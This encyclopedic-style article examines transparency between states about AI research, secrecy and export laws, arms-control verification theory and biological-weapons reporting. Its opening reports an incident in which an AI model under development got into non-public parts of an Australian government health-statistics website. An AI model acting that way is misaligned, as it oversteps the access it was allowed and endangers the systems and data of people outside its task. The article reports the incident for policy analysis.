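# Transparency between states about AI research, and the secrecy laws that limit it

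## What states would disclose about AI research, and what stands in the way

Governments whose companies and armed forces develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can find out things that other governments cannot: what their developers are training, what the finished systems can do, and what has gone wrong. Transparency between states about AI research means sharing some of this information with other states, either voluntarily or because a treaty requires it. Laws on classified information, exports, espionage and trade secrets forbid much of this sharing, and states often write exemptions for those laws into disclosure treaties.

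In June 2026, a model that the American company OpenAI was training and testing internally got into non-public parts of an Australian government website that reports statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia's government heard about the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

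Australia is an ally of the United States. If the website had instead belonged to a Chinese ministry, and a treaty required Washington to tell Beijing promptly whenever a model developed in the United States broke into a Chinese system, an American official would have to write the notice. The official could easily give the date and the website's address, but Beijing would also ask which model it was, whether anyone instructed it to break in, what weakness it used, how long it ran before somebody noticed, and whether the Pentagon uses the same model. Honest answers would help Chinese engineers prevent another break-in, but they would also show Chinese intelligence how good an American model is at breaking into computers. American law may also forbid the official from sending those answers.

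### Who has the information, and who wants it

The government probably does not have the answers, because the company has the logs and test results. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, observed that most developers of foundation models (general-purpose models that engineers can adapt to many tasks) are not governments. The same is true of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A treaty binds states, so a government needs a legal way to get facts from a company before it can share them with other states.

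Military and intelligence bodies hold a smaller and more closely guarded share of the information, such as how a model performs on classified tasks or which weapons depend on it. This information is not clearly separate from what companies know. Shoker and colleagues pointed to Palantir and Scale AI, American firms that were offering AI platforms for defence work by 2023. Engineers at such firms may know things that the state has classified.

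States sometimes cannot disclose information because nobody has it. A model's abilities are not obvious when its training ends, as Shoker and colleagues noted, and testers often find new ones afterwards. A government could report exactly how many chips a developer used, but it could report only the abilities that someone had thought to test for.

Rivals want the information partly because they fear surprise. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show what software can do. The Washington think tank CNAS argued in *AI and International Stability* (2021) that as military strength moves into software, leaders will find it harder to judge who is stronger and may miscalculate. CNAS also allowed that AI might instead improve intelligence services enough to make military power easier to judge.

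The fear of surprise can also make militaries less careful about safety. A military that expects its rival to field a new system soon may cut its own testing short to avoid coming second, and the rival may do the same. CNAS suggested that such pressure may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. Credible information that the other side was still testing would remove some of the reason to hurry. An accident in one country can also cause damage in another, as the Australian case showed, so foreign governments have a direct interest in learning what went wrong.

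States would also need disclosure to check each other's promises. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither army can tell from the outside whether the other is keeping to this agreement.

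States can also seek information about each other's AI research for their own advantage. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials value safety talks with China because the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The article appeared in a Hong Kong newspaper that Chinese officials also read.

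### Duties, measures and proof

A transparency obligation is a duty that one state owes another to disclose specified information or grant specified access. The imagined treaty contains one that calls for a notification, which is a message about a particular event, sent before it or soon after. Other treaties rely on declarations, in which a state regularly describes what it has or does. For example, an AI declaration might be made every January and list the data centres above a certain size. Declarations give a broad picture that goes out of date. Notifications provide current information, but someone has to decide quickly whether an event qualifies.

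A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an exchange of information, notice or visits that aims to reduce misjudgement between states, usually without proof of compliance. The term became popular during the Cold War, and the usual example is the direct line between Washington and Moscow. If one government uses the line to explain that a rocket on the other's radar carries a scientific instrument, the other can ask questions but still has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

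Verification means checking a state's claims against evidence that the state does not wholly control. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union declared how many missiles it had in the banned ranges and where it kept them. American inspectors then went to the sites, counted the missiles and watched Soviet crews destroy them. Soviet inspectors did the same for American missiles.

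Writers on AI do not always separate the two this sharply. Shoker and colleagues, following a United Nations list, treated "observation and verification" as one category of CBM. Their historical examples include the compulsory data exchanges under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, so a CBM can also be a transparency obligation. CNAS likewise counted monitoring among the usual tools of CBMs. The difference matters a good deal for secrecy, though, because a state chooses the words of a message it sends, but an inspector sees things that nobody prepared for disclosure, which may include unrelated secrets.

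Confidence-building measures appeal to wary governments partly because they are often voluntary, are easier to negotiate than treaties, and can be changed or dropped easily. States can also start small and turn them into formal rules later. The workshop's list for AI consisted of crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published documentation of models, marks that identify machine-made content, joint exercises (including "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave), and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. None of these requires a developer to hand over a model. Even so, Shoker and colleagues warned that states are often reluctant to enter security agreements that reveal too much about their capabilities.

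A carve-out is a clause or national law that exempts a state from a duty in certain kinds of cases. Suppose the imagined treaty also says that no party has to disclose information that its own law forbids it to release. If the model that broke into the Chinese ministry is also used in a classified Pentagon project, the United States might send a single line, or nothing, and still comply with the treaty.

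### Three kinds of secret

State secrets are facts that a government withholds because an adversary could use them against it. In the imagined incident, they might include the model's role in an intelligence agency, or the fact that American eavesdroppers had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. A government can generally release facts it has made secret, and does so when it expects to gain by it.

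Company secrets are different because the state doesn't own them. They would include how OpenAI had set up the training exercise, and perhaps the failure of an internal safeguard. A firm loses money when competitors learn such things, and it matters little to the firm whether they are in Hangzhou or Toronto. An official who discloses them, believing this serves the national interest, is still giving away the firm's property.

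Some information is dangerous whoever has it. If an AI model broke into a ministry's website, anyone who read about the flaw it used could also get in until the ministry's engineers repaired it. A workable recipe for a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer. Two governments' interests partly coincide in these cases, since both lose if a criminal group gets the information. They might sensibly share it with each other over a closed channel and keep it from everyone else. The same arrangement would be odd for the performance of a targeting system, which each government would want to hide from the other.

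A single fact can fall under all three descriptions. A training technique that makes a model much better at finding flaws in software is worth money to the company that invented it. An intelligence agency would want to keep the technique from rival states, and both the company and the agency would want to keep it from gangs. But the remedies differ. Waiting a few weeks may allow time to repair the flaw in the website, and a strict promise of confidentiality may satisfy a company, but neither does much to reassure a state that sees the recipient itself as the threat.

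### What goes into a frontier model

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. In a training run, computers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data, measure how far off each prediction is, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later stages reward the model for doing tasks well. A developer needs data, engineers who know the methods, and compute, meaning specialised chips and the electricity to run them for weeks or months.

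Engineers measure the compute in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Of the six operations per weight and token, two go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. Take a hypothetical model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data. The formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 9,500 years, so the developer uses some 35,000 of them for 100 days. They fill a large building and draw tens of megawatts. The weights that come out at the end, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, and a drive of that size fits in a pocket.

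Weights are sensitive because anyone who copies them can run the model, using far fewer chips than it took to train, and can cheaply retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take the copy back.

Training methods are almost as sensitive. A good one may take only a page to describe, and it lets the recipient get a better model out of the same chips. Such methods are most valuable to a country that cannot buy all the chips it wants. Bessent said in November 2026 that the American company Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department had just tightened access further, including to chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. A government that restricts chips in this way has an obvious reason to withhold methods that make up for a shortage of them.

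Safety findings reveal less. If OpenAI told Chinese developers that a model in training had unexpectedly accessed outside systems, they would know to look for the same behaviour in their own models, but they could not use the information to build one. Shoker and colleagues wrote that companies are often willing to publish their safety tests because research on safety is separate from research on performance. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested cooperation between the United States and China might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details.

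States can share safety tests with less risk than the results. A procedure for checking whether a model breaks into computers is fairly harmless to share. The finding that a particular model succeeded is both a safety warning and a measurement of an offensive capability, and a full account of how its safeguards failed would help anyone trying to defeat them.

### The position in December 2026

No public treaty obliges states to disclose frontier AI research to their rivals. The United States and China have made only political commitments. As the two presidents finished their September summit in Washington, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Hours later the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, although Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear what the governments would have to report,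 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In Shenzhen in November, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), but again neither side announced a duty to tell the other anything in particular.

Wider forums have not gone further on this point. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, judged that many international conversations on AI and security in 2025 were still about terminology and identifying concerns. United Nations members did agree that year to establish a scientific panel on AI. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that governments in Geneva had decided that month to start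 drafting rules for autonomous weapons. Those talks are about weapons that choose and attack targets, and the governments left open whether the rules will bind anyone. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally binding, but it does not require its parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

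## Why information that proves compliance can also endanger the state that gives it

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom let the other side's inspectors go wherever they like because the inspectors would see too much. Someone who walks through a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation for the scarcity of arms control is that each side expects the other to build weapons in secret. Coe and Vaynman found this explanation incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by allowing unrestricted inspections, which would soon expose any cheating without either government having to trust the other.

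Information that proves a state's compliance with an agreement may also help its adversaries, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), every agreement that involves monitoring has this trade-off, but its severity varies. A government required to tell a rival about its AI research would face it too, and the prospects for such a requirement depend heavily on how severe the trade-off is for AI.

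### A bargain between an arming state and its watcher

Coe and Vaynman described a game in which two states, a watcher and a state that could arm, divide something of fixed value, such as disputed territory, in each of an endless series of rounds. The watcher can end the bargaining with a costly response, such as an attack or an arms race, or offer the other state a share. The other state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and then accepts or rejects the offer. If it accepts, it can still spend money on arms in secret. That spending may fail, but if it succeeds, the watcher will find out, because a state that has become stronger wants its rival to know.

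If the arming state stays closed, the watcher has to rely on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. Opening up adds inspections, overflights or reports, which give the watcher a better chance of noticing secret arming. But this access may also help the watcher in a later war or arms race, because inspectors can find weak points and recruit informants.

Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and arms, and the watcher either tolerates this or responds. Coe and Vaynman noted in their online appendix that the arming state keeps its secrecy to deny the watcher an advantage in a fight, not to hide its arming, which the watcher takes for granted.

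Both could save money with a deal in which one side refrains from arming and the other offers it a larger share. In a "closed deal" the watcher relies on its own intelligence. Proposition 2 of the article gives the condition for one. With some of the subscripts written out as words, it is

δ[λ + τ(closed)(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ[Wᴮ(armed) − Pᴮ] − k

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | Weight that a state gives to the next round compared with the current one, below 1 |
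| λ | Chance that one round of spending on arms succeeds |
| k | Cost of that spending to B |
| τ(closed), τ(open) | Chance that A detects the spending when B is closed or open |
| Wᴮ(armed) | What B can expect from conflict once it has new arms |
| Wᴬ(open), Wᴮ(open) | What each state can expect from conflict while B is open |
| Nᴬ, Nᴮ | What each state can expect without a deal |
| Pᴬ, Pᴮ | What each state can expect after A catches B cheating |
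| S | Surplus from the deal: 1/(1 − δ) − Pᴬ − Pᴮ, where 1/(1 − δ) is the value of all rounds together |

The right-hand side is the expected net gain from cheating, which is the chance of success times what success would add, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what a cheater risks. It loses the surplus S if its arming succeeds and becomes visible, or if the arming fails and the watcher notices anyway. In a closed deal, the punishment is a return to having no deal, so Pᴬ and Pᴮ equal Nᴬ and Nᴮ.

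A closed deal fails if the watcher's intelligence is too poor for the size of the temptation. The arming state may then offer to open itself. Proposition 3 gives two conditions for an "open deal", and both must hold:

δ[λ + τ(open)(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ[Wᴮ(armed) − Pᴮ] − k

1 + δWᴬ(open) − k + δ[λWᴮ(armed) + (1 − λ)Nᴮ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Coe and Vaynman called the upper line the transparency requirement. It is the closed-deal condition with two changes: detection is better, and the watcher can punish a cheater by attacking while the cheater is still open. Pᴬ is therefore the larger of Wᴬ(open) and Nᴬ. Pᴮ is Wᴮ(open) if the watcher prefers to attack, and Nᴮ otherwise.

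The lower line is the security requirement. Each state has a way out of the deal. The watcher can attack or arm with the help of what it has learned, and the arming state can shut the inspectors out and arm openly. The deal lasts only if it has enough value to give both of them at least what they would get by leaving. (The 1 at the start is the value of the current round, because the arming state can break the deal only after it has accepted that round's offer.)

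More openness makes cheating easier to detect, so the transparency requirement is easier to meet. It also raises Wᴬ(open), and beyond some point the watching state would rather exploit what it knows than keep the peace. An open deal therefore exists only if the minimum openness that deters cheating does not exceed the maximum that is safe for the state being watched. The appendix gives a similar result for two states that can both arm and both watch.

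In Coe and Vaynman's model, if openness gave the watcher no military advantage, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however quickly the other side could arm. They therefore attributed the rarity of arms control to the trade-off between transparency and security, not to the fear of cheating alone. The result depends on the strong assumptions that monitoring costs nothing and never raises a false alarm, and that each state knows everything about the other's position except whether it is secretly arming.

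### A simplified example

This one-round example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the model, but it shows how the minimum and maximum move. Suppose the arming state gains 3 if it cheats undetected and loses 2 if the watcher catches it. If p is the chance of detection, the state's expected gain from cheating is 3(1 − p) − 2p, or 3 − 5p. Once p reaches 0.6, the state no longer expects to gain by cheating.

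Suppose the watcher's military gain from openness is 10sp, where p is the level of openness and s is how much useful information comes with each unit of detection. Peace is worth 4 to the watcher, so it keeps the deal as long as 10sp is no more than 4. If s = 0.5, openness is safe up to p = 0.8, and any level between 0.6 and 0.8 supports a deal. If s = 1, openness is safe only up to p = 0.4, where the arming state would still cheat, so no deal exists.

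The dividing line is at s = 2/3, so a treaty can become possible if negotiators find a way to check compliance that reveals less. Better satellites also help, because if the watcher could reach 0.6 from orbit, the other state could stay closed and s would no longer matter.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to establish whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it continued to obstruct inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

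Coe and Vaynman, who relied heavily on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, traced the obstruction to a second American campaign, to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but Saddam also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

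Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. To outsiders, a state hiding a violation looks much like one hiding an unrelated weakness.

The recordings and the pattern of blocked visits are good evidence of why Iraq refused. Coe and Vaynman also concluded that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is harder to accept because it assumes Washington would have settled for disarmament, and the covert campaign suggests that Washington also wanted Saddam gone.

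### Navies and armies between the wars

In the 1920s and 1930s, the same few governments negotiated over several kinds of weapons, which makes the cases easier to compare. They agreed to limit large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties, neither of which provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one before long.

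Armies and air forces were harder to watch. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this. Allied supervisors had monitored Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French admitted that the system had worked.

Britain would not accept such inspections at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had sunk to a dangerous level, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Those countries included France, a friend that Britain had promised to help defend against Germany under the Treaty of Locarno. Ministers feared that inspectors would show the promise to be worthless. The United States similarly worried that Japan might learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

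Britain feared inspections because they would have revealed that it had too few weapons, whether or not it had broken any limit. A government in that position has reason to refuse inspectors even if it intends to comply.

### The superpowers

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their long-range bombers and missiles, with inspectors on the ground to check. The Soviet Union refused, and Coe and Vaynman found that American officials privately doubted whether they could accept the inspections either. Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, which limited similar forces without inspectors. By then each side could check the other's forces by satellite. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles.

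In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) read the same history differently. In the early 1960s, Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the end of the decade, the missiles sat in underground silos and looked nothing like the space programme, so the two were easier to tell apart even without better cameras. The Soviet Union also had fewer weapons in 1964, so a freeze would have locked in its disadvantage. Both conditions changed before 1972, so comparing 1964 with 1972 can't show how much the satellites contributed.

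Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles failed in the early 1980s and succeeded in 1987. In the earlier round, the United States demanded inspections of any missile-related site at any time. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same rights. Critics in Washington called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have asked to see the factory where Kellogg's made the cereal. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA advised giving up inspections altogether.

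The hardest case was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles looked alike from the outside and had the same first stage. If American inspectors had opened every canister that left the factory, they would have learned a great deal about the SS-25. American engineers instead devised an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, without anyone opening the canister. American officials accepted that the Soviets could still hide some violations. The Soviets remained sensitive about the scanning, and later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

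Soviet leaders also changed their minds. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that openness would embarrass the generals without endangering the country. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the resistance had basically been an effort to hide Soviet inadequacies.

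Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the trade-off depends on what each government believes it must keep secret, and that such beliefs can change. This is encouraging for negotiators, but it makes the theory harder to test. Historians who judge the severity of the trade-off by what officials said about it may mistake an excuse for the real reason a government refused to share information.

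### Three inspections or seven

The negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests show how much the danger of giving information is a matter of judgement. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so verifying a complete ban would require on-site inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The Soviets regarded compulsory visits as espionage. The treaty the two sides signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

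The figures three and seven were both political decisions about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. In the model, the payoffs determine the minimum openness, but people in Washington argued about it, and some of them did not want a treaty.

An older group of scholars, including Nancy Gallagher, saw domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Daley used Gallagher's history of the test ban to show how this worked. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this would be, because that depended on the geology and on what other traces the digging would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed muffling would be easy and treated any remaining chance of evasion as fatal. Supporters pointed out how difficult it would be and what would happen to a government that got caught.

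Coe and Vaynman replied that these quarrels matter only because of the trade-off. If inspections were harmless, both governments could accept as many as the most suspicious hawk demanded. Hawks can block a treaty because they want inspections that the other side considers dangerous.

The reply works for hawks who have a fixed standard, but less well for opponents who raise the standard each time somebody meets it. Coe and Vaynman reported that American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that would have been unsafe for the United States, because they were confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad. Such offers leave the same record of demands and refusals as a severe trade-off does.

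The choice of cases also limits the theory. Coe and Vaynman picked negotiations that differed in period, weapons and governments, and found the trade-off in all of them. They noted that these arms races made up almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but this doesn't show that the trade-off caused that spending, or how often it has caused negotiations to fail in cases that nobody has studied this way. The documents do show that officials in several countries worried about the trade-off in private, when they had no audience to impress.

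### Technology with military and civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe tried to avoid selection bias by examining every type of weapon that modern states have used, 24 technologies in all. Almost all of these are "dual use", meaning they have both military and civilian uses. For each technology, they asked how easily an outsider can distinguish the military version from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

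If a technology's prohibited uses look like its permitted ones, inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating. Inspection is more dangerous for the inspected state when the technology has many uses, because inspectors who examine one use also learn about others. The 24 technologies studied gave 29 cases because some changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. The superpowers reached agreements | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often agreed, and relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
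| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States agreed on some, with intrusive inspections for nuclear plants | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost all attempts at agreement failed |

Vaynman and Volpe called the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Space technology moved into it around 1970. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell what Soviet ones were for. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses came to depend on them. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted the shuttle was civilian but could not find a way to prove it.

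The wider survey makes the argument more convincing than a handful of cases would, but it depends a good deal on judgements about which technologies are easy to distinguish and what counts as support. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, is a treaty in the dead zone, but the survey counts it as consistent with the theory because its verification is so poor.

### Where AI falls

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall in the dead zone. A military AI system would probably look like a civilian one unless inspectors could study its inner workings, and governments would refuse such inspections because the same methods would be in use throughout their armed forces and industries. Two years later they proposed a partial solution in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An "AI cartel" of leading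 states and companies would make military systems recognisable, for instance by running them on distinct hardware.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that controls on AI in general are unlikely to succeed, but is more hopeful about controlling attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. These attempts would need the largest data centres, which satellites can already see. States would reveal little more if they kept the computers that train these models separate from those that run military AI. The argument weakens if developers learn to spread a training run over many sites, or to achieve the same result with a much smaller one.

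The optimists and pessimists are partly talking about different facts. Coe and Vaynman's comparison of two steps in making nuclear weapons helps to separate these facts. Making the explosive material takes a few large plants that work slowly, so inspectors can watch it without seeing much else. Turning the material into a bomb is a small job that a state could do at many military bases. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran reflected this difference. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military bases.

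Training a frontier model is like making fissile material, because both need a large site and a long time. Adapting the finished model to pick targets is more like building the bomb, because a small team could do it in any office with a modest number of chips. A duty to report large training runs at commercial data centres should therefore involve a milder trade-off between proving compliance and protecting security than a duty to report what an army does with the models.

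Coe and Vaynman expected inspections to be safest in a country with a free press, at sites owned by civilian firms with no role in security. American AI companies are private, but Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists several that work with defence contractors, such as OpenAI with Anduril and Meta with Lockheed Martin.

Daley pointed out that the same data centre may serve civilian research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A foreign monitor checking the size of a training run might ask about the number of chips, the network traffic and the workload. The answers could also reveal how fast the country can mobilise computing power and which buildings do secret work. This is the same problem as with Saddam's palaces, and separating the buildings would help.

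Separate buildings do not prevent copying. An inspector can't take a missile home from a factory, but a training method or a set of weights is easy to carry off. In the model's terms, Wᴬ(open) can jump after a single disclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that mutual checks could speed up the transfer of technology between rivals, and proposes chips that could confirm compliance without revealing other information. However, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) cautions that verification methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

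Even routine figures may help a rival. Daley noted that a series of summary reports could show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store the reports until better AI was available to analyse them. A government that fears this will release less. The other side will then have more doubts and ask for more access, which will increase the first government's fear.

One side would lose more than the other. When the CIA studied mutual inspections in 1951, it expected the United States to learn more than the Soviet Union about general conditions, because Soviet society was so closed. But it expected the Soviets to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, according to Coe and Vaynman. Similarly, if two governments revealed the same kinds of information about AI, the one whose companies had better training methods would have more to lose.

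All of this assumes a treaty that limits something. An agreement that only requires states to share information changes the calculation, because nobody gives up a weapon. Hiding a training run should bring less advantage than breaking a ban, but the agreement also saves less money and prevents less danger. Suppose that in the simplified example concealment gains 1 instead of 3, and the agreement is worth 2 to the watcher instead of 4. Detection then has to reach only one third. With s = 0.5, openness is safe up to 0.4, so a deal is just possible. With s = 1, it is safe only up to 0.2, so no deal is possible.

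Daley considered a duty for the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and monitor them. Daley thought it might appeal to both countries if neither expected a small lead to last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn anyone.

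## How arms control made rivals exchange military information

Rival governments have often agreed to tell each other about their armed forces, despite the risk of helping an enemy. Four of these agreements are useful for thinking about AI. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention fill in yearly forms about their laboratories. The Vienna Document covers armies and exercises in Europe and Central Asia, and the Open Skies Treaty lets members photograph each other's territory from aircraft. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026.

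| | Biological weapons forms | Vienna Document | Open Skies | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Political commitment | Political commitment | Treaty | Treaty |
| States | 189 | 57 | 34 at its height | 2 |
| Information | Laboratories, biodefence work, outbreaks | Units, weapons, large exercises | Aerial images | Missiles, bombers, launchers, warhead totals |
| Timing | Yearly | Yearly, plus notice of exercises | Whenever a member flies, within quotas | Twice a year, plus notifications |
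| Who can check | Nobody routinely | Other members, on short visits | The images are the check | Inspectors and satellites |
| December 2026 | More returns than ever, few regular readers | Russia no longer takes part in practice | In force without the United States and Russia | Expired |

### A yearly form about biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons but permits research on defences against them. It is the closest of the four to AI, because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon and much of the work is done in civilian laboratories. The convention has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to prevent "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and in 1991 they expanded the reporting forms to roughly what they are today.

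The six forms cover high-containment laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publications, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. For each main biodefence site, a government reports the floor space, number of staff, funding, publication policy and kinds of microbes studied. It does not have to report experimental results or which attacks its defences would fail to stop. The forms are due on 15 April each year and cover the previous calendar year, so in March the newest information may be more than two years old.

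Participation was low at first, with at most half of the members submitting a return in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with 53 experts. Members submitted 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) by CBW Events, a project that reports on the convention's meetings. They had submitted 108 for 2025 by 12 September that year, according to a background paper that the convention's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), wrote for a United Nations conference on the Middle East.

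The unit's head, Daniel Feakes, gave delegates more detail in an August 2025 briefing, transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Thirty-five members had never sent in a return, down from 62 in 2020. Governments can publish their returns or restrict them to other members, who need a password. They had restricted 65 per cent of the 2025 returns. Some governments file both a public version and a restricted one, as the United States and Belgium did in 2023.

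Few officials who write the returns read other countries' returns regularly. The unit polled about 60 of them at a workshop, and of those who answered, 7 per cent read other countries' returns regularly, 34 per cent sometimes, 30 per cent hardly ever and 29 per cent never. Intelligence analysts, who were presumably not at the workshop, may read them more often. Feakes also reported that in many countries the responsible official has no legal power to demand the information from laboratories or other ministries.

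Nobody routinely checks the returns. A member with doubts can ask for consultations or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any permanent member of the Council can veto the request. Experts told Shearer and colleagues that governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that others could not find elsewhere. For example, the Soviet Union submitted returns from 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Moscow did not admit to until 1992.

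Members still disagree about whether they have to take part. The 1986 decision created "politically binding" measures, which some governments consider mandatory and others voluntary. CBW Events reported in *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) that members mostly restated old positions when they discussed the question again in August 2025, although several delegations supported making the returns compulsory.

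Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting information for the returns had also taught them what was happening in their own country's laboratories and who was responsible for it.

States can also use the same information to accuse each other. In 2022 Russia alleged that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were working on biological weapons, but it failed to persuade the Security Council to investigate. Russia has proposed that states also report their military biological work abroad. Several of the experts thought the proposal was politically motivated. One would have liked the information but could not take the proposal seriously, partly because somebody might twist the answers into disinformation.

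### The protocol that failed in 2001

Between 1995 and 2001 the members negotiated a protocol that would have made it compulsory for states to declare the sites and activities of greatest concern. To check these declarations, international staff would have visited some declared sites at random and could have gone to others to clear up doubts.

The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would endanger national security and confidential business information, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, Mahley was arguing that catching a cheat required more openness than was safe for the United States. This is plausible for biology, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon,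 and a visitor who sees nothing suspicious today learns little about last month's work.

The United States also kept some of its biological research secret. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret projects, according to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Defence officials had built a small plant from off-the-shelf equipment to produce a harmless stand-in for anthrax. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet in Project Clear Vision. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to engineer a strain of anthrax that resisted vaccines, as Russian scientists had done. The American government maintained that all this was legal defensive research. It had not mentioned Clear Vision in its annual returns, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Clear Vision*.

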